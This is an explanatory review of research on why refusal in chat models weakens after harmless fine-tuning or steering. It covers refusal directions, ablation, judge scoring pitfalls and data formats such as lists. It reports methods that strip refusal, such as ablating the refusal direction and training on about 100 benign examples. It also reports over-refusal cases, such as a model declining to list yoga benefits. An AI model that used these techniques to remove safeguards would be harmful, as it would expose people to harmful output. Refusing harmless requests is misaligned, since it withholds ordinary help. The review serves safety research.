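# Which ordinary capabilities are entangled with refusal behavior in language models

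## How language models refuse, and how overlap with other skills is tested

A chat model answers most requests and refuses a small share, mainly those for help with something harmful. Developers train models to refuse, but researchers have repeatedly found that refusal becomes less reliable after someone trains, prompts or steers the model to do something harmless, such as answer in lists, output JSON (a text format that programs can read) or play a character. Refusal is entangled with another ability if training, using or altering that ability changes refusal more than an unrelated change of equal size would. This comparison is the hardest part to establish, because many disturbances to a network change refusal somewhat.

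### From pretraining to refusal

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives, so it may continue a question with more questions. Instruction training then uses requests paired with good replies. In this stage, people or other models often also pick the better of two answers, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests, with a refusal as the good reply or the preferred answer.

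All of these stages adjust the same weights. Companies may put separate filters around a model, but the model's own refusals come from the same network that writes its poems and code, so a change aimed at one skill could also affect refusal.

### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that the activation's length along a direction indicates how strongly the property is present.

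The usual way to find a direction is a difference of means. For refusal, researchers run the model on two groups of requests, average the activations of each group, and subtract:

r = mean(refused or harmful) − mean(harmless)

The older method for finding a refusal direction contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead contrasts refused requests with non-refused ones, then checks the resulting direction by adding it and by removing it. The choice of contrast matters less in a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests than in one that does not.

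Those two operations are steering and ablation. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation h while the model runs, h' = h + αr, where α sets the strength. Ablation takes out whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. If r has length 1, then

h' = h − (h·r)r

where h·r, the dot product, is the reading along r.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these tools to 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions across layers, at the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, and kept the one that did best on held-out requests. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and produced unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.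 For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the refusal direction left general ability mostly intact. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics) rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions on conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to the kinds of requests models refuse. They called their result an existence proof and acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Later work found more than one refusal direction.

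The worry about harm was well placed. If every harmful request in the sample gets a refusal and every harmless one gets an answer, no average can tell the two properties apart. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore looked at the mismatches, harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, Zhao and colleagues found, activations group by whether the request is harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few template tokens later, they group by whether the model is going to refuse. In Llama 2 the two directions have a cosine of only about 0.1, Zhao and colleagues report. (The cosine measures alignment: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle.)

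Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish the two. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model was supposed to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which they interpreted as a sign that the model's judgment of harm had not changed.

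The test shows that the directions do different things, but it is weaker evidence that steering toward refusal leaves the judgment of harm alone. "No" is itself a word of refusal, and steering toward refusal also produced "No" for a request to make a bomb, where the right answer was "Certainly". In the comments on the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked what would happen without the two fixed answers. A reply described mixed results, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining.

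*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replicated the separation in five model families, but in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions lie close together around layer 12 and approach a right angle only in the late layers. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) read the harmfulness direction at the instruction's last token, as Zhao's group had, and found that the identity of that token explained the readings in 71 of 75 training runs. A direction meant to capture harm can therefore partly capture how the sentences in a dataset end.

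### What overlap costs

A two-number example shows why the angle between directions matters. Let the refusal direction be r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let the activation be h = (3, 1). Suppose a second skill has the direction s = (1, 0), so that its reading is just the first number, 3. Ablating refusal gives

h·r = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

h' = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08)

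The refusal reading is now 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0, as intended. But the skill's reading has also dropped, from 3 to 1.44, even though the edit targeted only refusal. The drop equals (h·r)(r·s), here 2.6 × 0.6 = 1.56, where r·s is the cosine between the two directions. With a cosine of 0.1, the skill's reading would have dropped by only 0.26, and with the directions at right angles it would not have changed.

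The damage runs the other way too. Ablating the skill leaves (0, 1), and the refusal reading falls from 2.6 to 0.8.

All this is geometry, and a changed reading alters behavior only if later layers use it. Hence the need for tests on working models.

### Three tests of entanglement

To test whether a skill is entangled with refusal, researchers can train a model on the skill and measure how refusal changes, compare the model's internal directions for the two abilities, or intervene on one and measure the effect on the other. A convincing case for entanglement would need positive results from all three tests, each with a control that rules out simpler explanations.

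The most direct test is to fine-tune a model and count its refusals before and after. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, updating either all the weights (full-parameter) or only a small added set (LoRA). It is benign when the data contain no harmful requests or harmful answers. The test needs a control in which the same model gets an equal amount of unrelated training, because refusal is unusually easy to disturb. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a Llama 3 model that had complied with none of the harmful test requests complied with 59.6% of them after a small amount of full-parameter training on general, harmless instructions. Two other abilities that models had acquired, on science questions and on news articles, declined far less under the same training. Without the control, a drop in refusals after training on JSON can't be attributed to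 JSON in particular.

Matching a skill dataset and its control in size may not be enough, because the wording of the instructions can also affect safety scores. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compared four harmless datasets with identical answers, the same number of examples and the same training budget, differing only in how the instructions were worded. After training, the highest and lowest safety scores were 0.96 points apart, while training on the original wording barely changed the score, from 1.01 to 1.00. A skill dataset and its control can easily differ in wording by accident.

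When fine-tuning stops also affects the result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested them after every pass through the data. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first two passes and then rarer again, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended about where they had started. An experimenter who stopped early would report a collapse in safety that someone training to the best task accuracy would not see. They propose using performance on the skill to decide how long to train, which also confirms that the model learned it.

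Comparing directions takes less compute because it requires no training, but "more overlap than chance" depends on how chance is defined. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.01. Real activations do not fill the space evenly, however, so a fairer control draws random directions that vary the way the model's activations do. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used both controls to test whether the refusal direction in OLMo-3, an open model with published intermediate stages, already exists in the base model. The base model's closest equivalent had a cosine of 0.155 with the finished refusal direction, compared with 0.012 for pure chance and less than 0.070 for 95% of the matched random directions. The base model therefore has a weak precursor, and most of the direction forms after pretraining.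 This is somewhat at odds with earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites for the finding that base models already refuse substantially. Both could be true if base models refuse through a partly different mechanism, though the cosine comes from one model.

The right baseline for a cosine also depends on the token. Just before OLMo-3 begins its reply, its activations vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and Reblitz-Richardson puts the corresponding chance level at 0.41. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be unremarkable there, although it would be striking in the middle of a sentence.

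A small cosine between two directions does not rule out entanglement. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) measured a cosine of −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B between the refusal direction and a direction for a compliant persona, where a persona is the character a model presents. For a random direction, the cosine stayed below 0.045 in absolute value. Yet steering along the persona direction cut refusal from 97.4% to 1.6%, far more than the small negative cosine would suggest.

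Only intervention shows that one ability depends on the other. As a control, researchers repeat the intervention at equal strength along random directions. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy in judging right from wrong fell from 0.75 to 0.604, while random ablations left it at 0.747. In OLMo-3, ablating refusal lowered accuracy only from 0.75 to 0.73, so the dependence found in Llama is not a general property of refusal. The control also revealed a false positive. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a harmfulness direction had appeared to flip 23% of its judgments, but it flipped none when the test was rerun alongside a random direction at matched strength.

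Zhong and Li tested what would undo their persona steering. Removing the persona direction at layer 22 brought the refusal rate back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there, as a control, left it at 1.6%.

An intervention can also break the model. Steering hard enough along any direction degrades every skill, including refusal, so experimenters have to check that general ability survived. Arditi and colleagues used exam scores for this check. Zhong and Li used 50 everyday questions, which their steered models answered coherently and without a single refusal, but these answers turned out to be a poor predictor of how the same models handled harmful questions.

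### How researchers score refusal

Much of this literature reports one number, the share of harmful requests a model answers. Papers call it the attack success rate even when nobody is attacking the model; harmful-compliance rate is a plainer name. The rate can change for reasons unrelated to refusal, because some replies neither refuse nor give harmful help.

The simplest way to measure refusal is to count replies that contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This doesn't show whether the remaining replies are dangerous or gibberish, so Arditi and colleagues added a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta trained to flag harmful text. But classifiers can also mislabel replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. A later version of Llama Guard labeled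 many of these empty replies unsafe, which made a loss of capability look like a loss of safety. The study's measures of compliance and harmfulness disagreed even on a dataset of ordinary written answers, where incoherence was unlikely.

Composite scores can err in the other direction. StrongREJECT, a widely used judge, combines three ratings, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sets out the formula:

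score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is rated 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. A reply scores 0 if it refuses, but also if it complies and is completely vague and unconvincing. A model that had lost both its ability to refuse and its ability to write would therefore be scored as very safe.

Something close to this happened to Zhong and Li, who ran several judges over the same replies from Llama-3.1-8B to 313 harmful requests:

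| Measure | Unmodified | Persona steering | Persona steering, refusal direction added early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 97.4% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Harmful compliance | 1.0% | 42.2% | 95.8% |
| Neither ("degenerate") | 1.6% | 56.2% | 1.6% |
| Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | 1.0% | 41.9% | 98.1% |
| Mean StrongREJECT score (0 to 1) | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.008 |
| Leaked harmful detail (0 to 3) | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

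The steered model in the middle column looks nearly safe by its StrongREJECT score, although it had almost stopped refusing. In the last column, Llama Guard flagged almost every reply, while the other two judges found almost nothing harmful. The 95.8% comes from counting a reply as harmful if either Llama Guard or StrongREJECT flags it, so it probably overstates the real harm by a wide margin. The "degenerate" label is also rough because it covers every reply that fits no other category, including 25.9% of replies from an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, which answered everyday questions coherently.

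Results depend heavily on how the judge classifies borderline responses. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and treats a request for clarification as ambiguous. People agree more about whether a response is a refusal than about whether it is harmful. *PowerBench* (2026) compared its judge with human annotators and found that it agreed with them on refusal about as well as they agreed with one another. Agreement on harmfulness was lower, and the paper leaves those verdicts out. A refusal can also hide an ability, since a model that declines to explain why a request is dangerous may still be able to explain it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore scores refusal, harmful output, recognition of harm and coherence separately.

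Tests of refusal also need harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate on harmful ones. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Joad and colleagues test for both problems with 200 requests in four equal groups: harmful requests that the unmodified model refuses, harmful requests it answers, harmless requests it refuses, and harmless requests it answers. The unmodified model's accuracy is therefore exactly 50%. Steering Gemma-2-9B along a safety-related refusal direction raised its refusal rate to 100% on both harmful and harmless requests, so its accuracy stayed at 50%.

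## Following ordinary instructions

After pretraining, a chat model first learns to answer users' requests, and refusing is an exception. Further training on answering requests might therefore weaken refusal, even if every request is harmless. Much of the research on this uses two public datasets of requests and answers. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 that employees of the software company Databricks wrote by hand.

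### The first experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through each set. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the replies for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies rated 5, a stricter measure than most harmful-compliance rates.

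| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset comes with its own system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Training on Alpaca for more passes did not necessarily raise the rate further, probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at writing harmful answers. With every dataset, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suspected that safety training had covered these categories less thoroughly, though the pretraining text could also be the cause.

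They offered two explanations for the overall decline. The models might have forgotten some of their safety training, as networks tend to lose old tasks while learning new ones, or helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict, so that training for one weakens the other. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%), and the original model's rate was 5.5%. Both explanations are consistent with these results. The experiments also had no control with unrelated training, so we can't conclude that training on instructions caused the decline.

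The effect also appears in models released after 2023. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that LoRA training on Dolly substantially raised mean StrongREJECT scores, to 0.300 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.204 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.224 for Qwen2.5-32B. The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one.

### A hundred examples

The most detailed recent measurements come from *When Safety Routing Breaks*. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on random samples of Alpaca. They tested refusal on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests that grew out of Qi's work, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They tested general ability on MMLU and two other exams. For the models as Meta and Alibaba released them, the results were:

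| Model and method | Harmful compliance: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full-parameter | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, full-parameter | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

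A hundred harmless examples were enough to make Llama answer three quarters of the harmful requests. Dolly had a similar effect, with Llama answering 66.9% of them and Qwen 73.6%.

The researchers describe the accompanying loss of general ability as mild, but their results for Llama make that hard to accept. After 100 examples, Llama had lost 13.6 points on MMLU, 8 on yes/no reading questions and 12 on school science. After 5,000, its MMLU score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Llama may have stopped refusing as part of a wider breakdown. Qwen fits the description better, since it lost under 5 points on MMLU while its harmful compliance rose to 63.6%.

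They also base their case for an asymmetry on the science and news skills mentioned earlier, which they taught the models before the Alpaca training. After that training, accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. Scores for recall of news articles fell from 46.2 to 39.8 in Llama and from 39.4 to 37.9 in Qwen. These losses are smaller than the loss of refusal, which suggests that refusal is fragile. They don't show that refusal is linked to instruction following, because the comparison varies the skill tested and keeps the training the same.

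The LoRA rows are more informative because general ability hardly changed. Llama's harmful compliance dropped slightly, to 2.4%, after 100 examples, but rose to 44.8% after 5,000, with MMLU still at 65.3. So a model can lose much of its refusal while keeping nearly all of its general ability, though Qwen hardly changed on the same data. The effect of the same instructions ranged from a small improvement to a collapse, depending on the model and on how training could change the weights.

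Even the Qwen result may not be stable. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca with LoRA, using 10,000 examples, and measured a rise from 10.7% to 51.4% on HEx-PHI. They used twice as much data as the other study, a different judge (Llama Guard 3) and different training settings, and nothing in the two studies shows which of these differences matters. The studies agree better on Llama-3.1-8B. On DirectHarm4, another set of harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues measured 11.0% before training, 26.3% after 1,000 random Alpaca examples and 61.8% after 10,000. The older Llama-3-8B reached only 23.8% after 10,000 Alpaca examples but 79.0% after 10,000 Dolly examples.

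Refusing every harmful request before fine-tuning evidently does not indicate how much refusal will survive it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested three versions of Llama with extra safety training, all of which initially refused every harmful request in HEx-PHI. Two had been trained on about 256 or 10,000 additional examples of refusals, and the third had learned from pairs of replies to prefer the safe one. After full-parameter training on 100 Alpaca examples, the version with 256 refusals complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests, more than the released model did after the same training. The version with 10,000, which is the model mentioned earlier, complied with 59.6%, and the version trained on pairs complied with 67.0%.

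The measured damage also depends on the choice of test requests. On the StrongREJECT requests, the released Llama had a refusal rate of 44.8%. The 10,000 extra examples raised it to 90.5%, and 100 Alpaca examples brought it back to 47.0%. By this measure, ordinary instructions undid the added safety training and left the model about where Meta had released it. On HEx-PHI, the same sequence left the model far less safe than the released version.

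### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

To explain why refusal gives way so easily, *When Safety Routing Breaks* turns to Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its weights. Take a harmful request x and a refusal y. The gradient g of log p(y | x) gives the rate at which the refusal's log-probability changes as each weight changes. Averaging over many requests gives a matrix:

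F = mean(g gᵀ)

If training changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the model's distribution of replies drifts from the original by approximately

drift ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue gives the sensitivity along that direction. The researchers call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness. With a sharpness of 4, a step of length 0.1 in the most sensitive direction causes a drift of ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02. If the sharpness is multiplied by 11.2, the same step causes a drift of 0.224.

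They calculated F separately for blocks of weights in each layer, once with 100 harmful requests and refusals, and once with 100 science questions and their correct answers. Before the added safety training, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured sensitivity for refusal, compared with 27.1% for science. Refusal therefore seems to depend on fewer directions, so a change that happens to affect one of them would do more damage.

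Safety training then reduced the sharpness for refusal about a hundredfold across most layers. After 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness kept falling in the middle layers. But in the last layer, it rose 11.2-fold in the matrix that writes the feed-forward block's output into the activation, compared with 1.2-fold for science. The researchers argue from this that the model still represents a request as harmful in its earlier layers, but its late layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing.

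The way F is calculated could explain some of these numbers. The calculation uses a refusal as the fixed target, and the gradient for a target is small when the model already gives it a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls. Safety training makes refusals nearly certain, so it would shrink F under almost any theory, and fine-tuning that makes refusals unlikely would enlarge F again. Science accuracy fell less, which would help explain the modest 1.2. The calculation is a weaker explanation for the location of the rise, since the middle layers moved in the opposite direction. But the researchers measured the sharpening after refusal had already failed, and the model had been unusually flat beforehand, so the measurement can't show whether the sharpening caused the failure or resulted from it.

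### The refusal signal

The study's next measurement looks for the refusal signal itself. Normally a model converts activations into scores for possible next tokens only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer, which shows what the model would have written had it stopped there. At the position where the reply begins, the researchers calculated

margin = highest score of a refusal token − highest score of a compliance token

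In the safety-trained Llama, the margin of refusal over compliance became positive near the output. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still climbed through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score climbed earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive. Something in the model still favored refusal after this training.

They then ran the same request through both versions of the model and copied the activation at one layer from the safety-trained version into the fine-tuned one. This is activation patching, and its effect is the share of the gap in margins that the copy closes:

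effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (safety-trained margin − fine-tuned margin)

For instance, if the two models had margins of −4 and +6, a patch that produced a margin of +5.69 would have an effect of 96.9%, the figure the researchers report for the last layer. Copying in the other direction turned the safety-trained model's refusal margin negative.

This does not prove their claim that the last layer causes the switch. Only a rescaling step and the conversion into token scores come after that layer, so copying its activation copies nearly everything that decides the next token. The effect there would be close to 100% even if the damage had arisen ten layers earlier. The effect's growth with depth is better evidence, and it suggests that the change builds up across layers. Testing the last layer specifically would require swapping its weights between the two models while leaving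 the incoming activations alone.

### Recognition of harm after fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using directions instead of weights. In Llama-3-8B, they computed a perception direction from the difference between harmless and harmful requests at the last token of the prompt. They computed a compliance direction by averaging over the tokens of each reply and subtracting the average for refusals from the average for harmful answers to the same requests. The two directions are nearly at right angles in the middle layers, much as Zhao's group had found for harmfulness and refusal.

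Zhang and colleagues compared the readings for harmful requests before and after benign fine-tuning. The compliance reading rose markedly from the middle layers onward, while the perception reading shifted only slightly toward the harmless side. Even a small shift could mean that the model now mistakes harmful requests for harmless ones, so they also plotted the activations in two dimensions. The harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate groups. They concluded that fine-tuned models can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but comply more.

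The perception direction may partly capture differences in wording, because the harmful requests came from one dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The compliance direction contrasts refusals with harmful answers, so it mixes the tendency to answer with the content of the answer. Still, the results are consistent between a study of weights and token scores and a study of activations, and neither study found that benign fine-tuning erases the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

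This counts against the simplest version of forgetting, in which the model loses what it learned about harm. It doesn't rule out a narrower version, in which the model keeps that knowledge but loses the connection between it and refusal. In practice, the narrower version is hard to distinguish from a general increase in compliance.

### Recovery

A little safety training restores refusal, as we would expect if the model can still recognize harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 10 safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% in both model families after training on 100 Alpaca examples. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

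Restoring refusal did not restore general ability. Llama with the 256 extra refusals scored 66.5 on MMLU before the Alpaca training, 30.6 after 5,000 Alpaca examples, and 32.7 after refusal was restored. A few examples can apparently repair refusal in a model that is still badly damaged in other ways, which fits the idea that refusing requires little of the network.

Refusal is quick to teach from scratch, so the speed of the repair may not mean that the old refusal mechanism was still intact, though it is often read that way. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that 100 safety examples among 20,000 ordinary instructions began to reduce harmful answers in models with no earlier safety training. Too many safety examples made the models refuse harmless requests as well. The recovery experiments did not test for over-refusal, so it might partly explain a rate of 0%. On the yes/no reading questions,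 the versions that had received 10,000 extra refusals and then full-parameter training lost 10.6 points (Llama) and 13.0 points (Qwen) during the repair. Most other scores held steady or rose a little.

The researchers also tried to repair the models without changing their weights, by starting every reply with an apology. Harmful compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the fine-tuned Llama with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. They argue that the models must already have had knowledge of safety, because an apology adds none. However, a refusal is the natural way to continue a reply that opens with an apology, whatever the request. Without results for harmless requests, it isn't clear how much recognition of harm contributed to the drop.

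### Whether the instructions are responsible

None of these fine-tuning studies included the control needed to support a claim of entanglement. A fair control might be a model trained for just as long on plain articles that contain no requests or answers.

When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 1,000 random Dolly examples, its rate of harmful compliance on DirectHarm4 rose from 12.8% to 37.0%. When they instead used 1,000 Dolly examples that they had predicted to be low-risk, the rate fell to 2.0%. The low-risk examples mostly involved classifying text, extracting information or answering questions about a supplied passage. Brainstorming and open questions, which had longer answers, were more common among the examples rated as risky. The rate counts replies that Llama Guard flags as harmful, so part of the drop may come from answers too short to contain anything harmful. Even so,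 training on the same number of ordinary instructions can evidently make a model either more or less compliant with harmful requests, so practice in following instructions can't be the whole cause of the change.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tried to find the examples responsible for unsafe answers in a much larger set, the 939,343 instructions of the open Tulu 3 dataset. They removed the fifth that their measure linked most closely to such answers and trained small models on the rest. Harmful compliance under attack fell, from 38% to 30% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and the models mostly kept their general ability. The removed examples tended to be direct ones, such as simple coding tasks. Reddy and colleagues suggest that these may reinforce immediate compliance, but call the pattern "suggestive rather than established". The pattern also fits poorly with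 the finding that open questions with long answers are the risky ones.

According to *Safety Offset Learning*, when developers try to correct over-refusal, a model that unlearns refusal on harmless requests can also unlearn it on harmful ones.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may explain some harmful compliance, but the two are at most loosely connected. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested the connection by reducing sycophancy. Fine-tuning for ordinary sycophancy had weakened refusal when users pressed for an answer, and reducing sycophancy restored only part of that refusal. In a 35-billion-parameter model, a 62.0% reduction in sycophancy produced a relative increase in refusal of only 2.1%. In a 2-billion-parameter model, refusal declined.

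*Tulu 3* (2024) found little sign that safety data weakens a model's other skills, which would be expected if helpfulness and harmlessness were bound to conflict. Removing the safety data from the instruction mix lowered the safety average but left most other skills about the same. Qi and colleagues tested the reverse, whether other training weakens safety, and a conflict could in principle run in only one direction. Still, the *Tulu 3* result shows that a developer can train refusal and other skills together without weakening the other skills much.

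Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested the effect of examples in the conversation, which don't change a model's weights. They added harmless requests with helpful answers to conversations that also contained harmful ones. The harmless examples made harmful compliance less common in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, had no significant effect in OLMo-3.1-32B, and raised it slightly in GPT-OSS-20B. If the models had simply picked up a habit of complying, harmful compliance should have increased in all four. OLMo's developers also publish its intermediate stages, so Dai and Patel could test a version that had completed instruction training but not preference training. In that version, harmless examples did increase harmful compliance, and Dai and Patel describe its refusals as entangled with general cooperativeness. After preference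 training, the effect was no longer detectable.

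## Writing lists and matching other styles

Some harmless examples weaken refusal far more than others. Researchers looking for what the damaging ones have in common first found, in 2024, that many are lists.

### Lists among the most damaging examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, started from Llama-2-7b-Chat, which gave no fully harmful answer to any of 520 harmful requests. They ranked the harmless examples in Alpaca and Dolly by their similarity to known harmful examples. One ranking compared the model's activations, and another compared gradients, which indicate how training on an example would change the weights. They fine-tuned the model on the 100 top-ranked examples and had GPT-3.5 rate its replies to the harmful requests from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as compliance.

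Training on the top-ranked Alpaca examples raised harmful compliance to 71.0% with the activation ranking and 66.5% with the gradient ranking, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%, about the same as the harmless top-ranked examples.

He and colleagues found many lists, bullet points and mathematics questions among the selected examples. The top examples by activation were all lists. In one version of the gradient ranking, 45 of the top 100 examples asked for a list, and in another, 32 were mathematics or unit conversions.

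Lists could have ranked highly only because harmful instructions often come as numbered steps, which a harmless list may resemble in layout, whether or not layout is related to refusal. He et al. therefore ran two tests that did not depend on the ranking. They trained the model on randomly chosen lists and mathematics questions, and they rewrote the answers in their random examples as lists.

| 100 Alpaca examples used for training | Harmful compliance (mean of five runs) | Standard deviation |
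|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Random lists | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Random mathematics questions | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Random, answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |
| Top-ranked by activation | 71.0% | 2.0 |

The rewriting test comes closest to providing the control that the experiments on general instructions lacked. The requests and the number of examples stayed the same, and only the format of the answers changed, yet harmful compliance rose more than fourfold. Oddly, the rewritten answers increased it more than real lists did. This may be partly because most of these requests had not asked for a list, so the model was learning to give one unprompted.

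Training on the 100 top-ranked examples also increased harmful compliance in models that were not used to select them, though the effect was smaller. In Llama-3-8B, harmful compliance was 57.0% after training on these examples and 25.9% after training on random ones. In Gemma 7B, the figures were 49.3% and 34.2%.

### Later searches for damaging examples

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, repeated the search with newer models and a different ranking, which compared activations at the layer where small changes to the weights most affected refusal. On average, 1,000 Alpaca examples contain 276 point-by-point answers. The 1,000 top-ranked examples contained 516 for Llama-3-8B, 558 for Qwen2.5-7B and 872 for Llama-3.1-8B.

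Training Llama-3.1-8B on its top-ranked examples raised harmful compliance from 3.5% to 39.0% on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Random examples raised it to 18.5%, and the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples lowered it to 0%.

This supports the earlier finding about lists, but Li and colleagues did not train on lists separately, and their ranking also relied on resemblance to harmful answers. The top-ranked answers were also long, averaging 333 to 354 tokens compared with 138 for the whole dataset, so either the layout or the length could have caused the damage.

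In the largest search, Reddy and colleagues found that lists did not stand out in the fifth of the Tulu 3 data that their gradient measure singled out. In a mathematics subset whose answers include running code, their filter removed examples containing an error message at 1.71 times the usual rate. It also tended to remove arithmetic word problems. Length did not explain the selection, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 major subsets.

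Reddy and colleagues also applied the 2024 gradient ranking to the same data. The table shows how often an automated attack succeeded against small models trained on each version:

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Fifth removed by the 2024 ranking | Fifth removed by Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |

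A ranking that had found extremely damaging examples in Alpaca made almost no difference when applied to Tulu 3. But the two experiments are very different. Tulu 3 contains its own safety data, and Reddy's filter removed about 40% of the examples in two of its safety subsets, including some plain refusals. Reddy and colleagues characterized the removed examples by comparing word and word-pair frequencies, which could easily miss a difference in layout. Their results show that lists are not the main danger in every dataset, but don't settle whether lists are harmful where they are common.

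### Style wording in harmful requests

A request can also ask for a list. In "create a list of healthy snacks", the first four words set the style and the last two give the subject. Many of the harmful requests researchers use as tests have the same structure. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) asked how much the style wording contributes to compliance.

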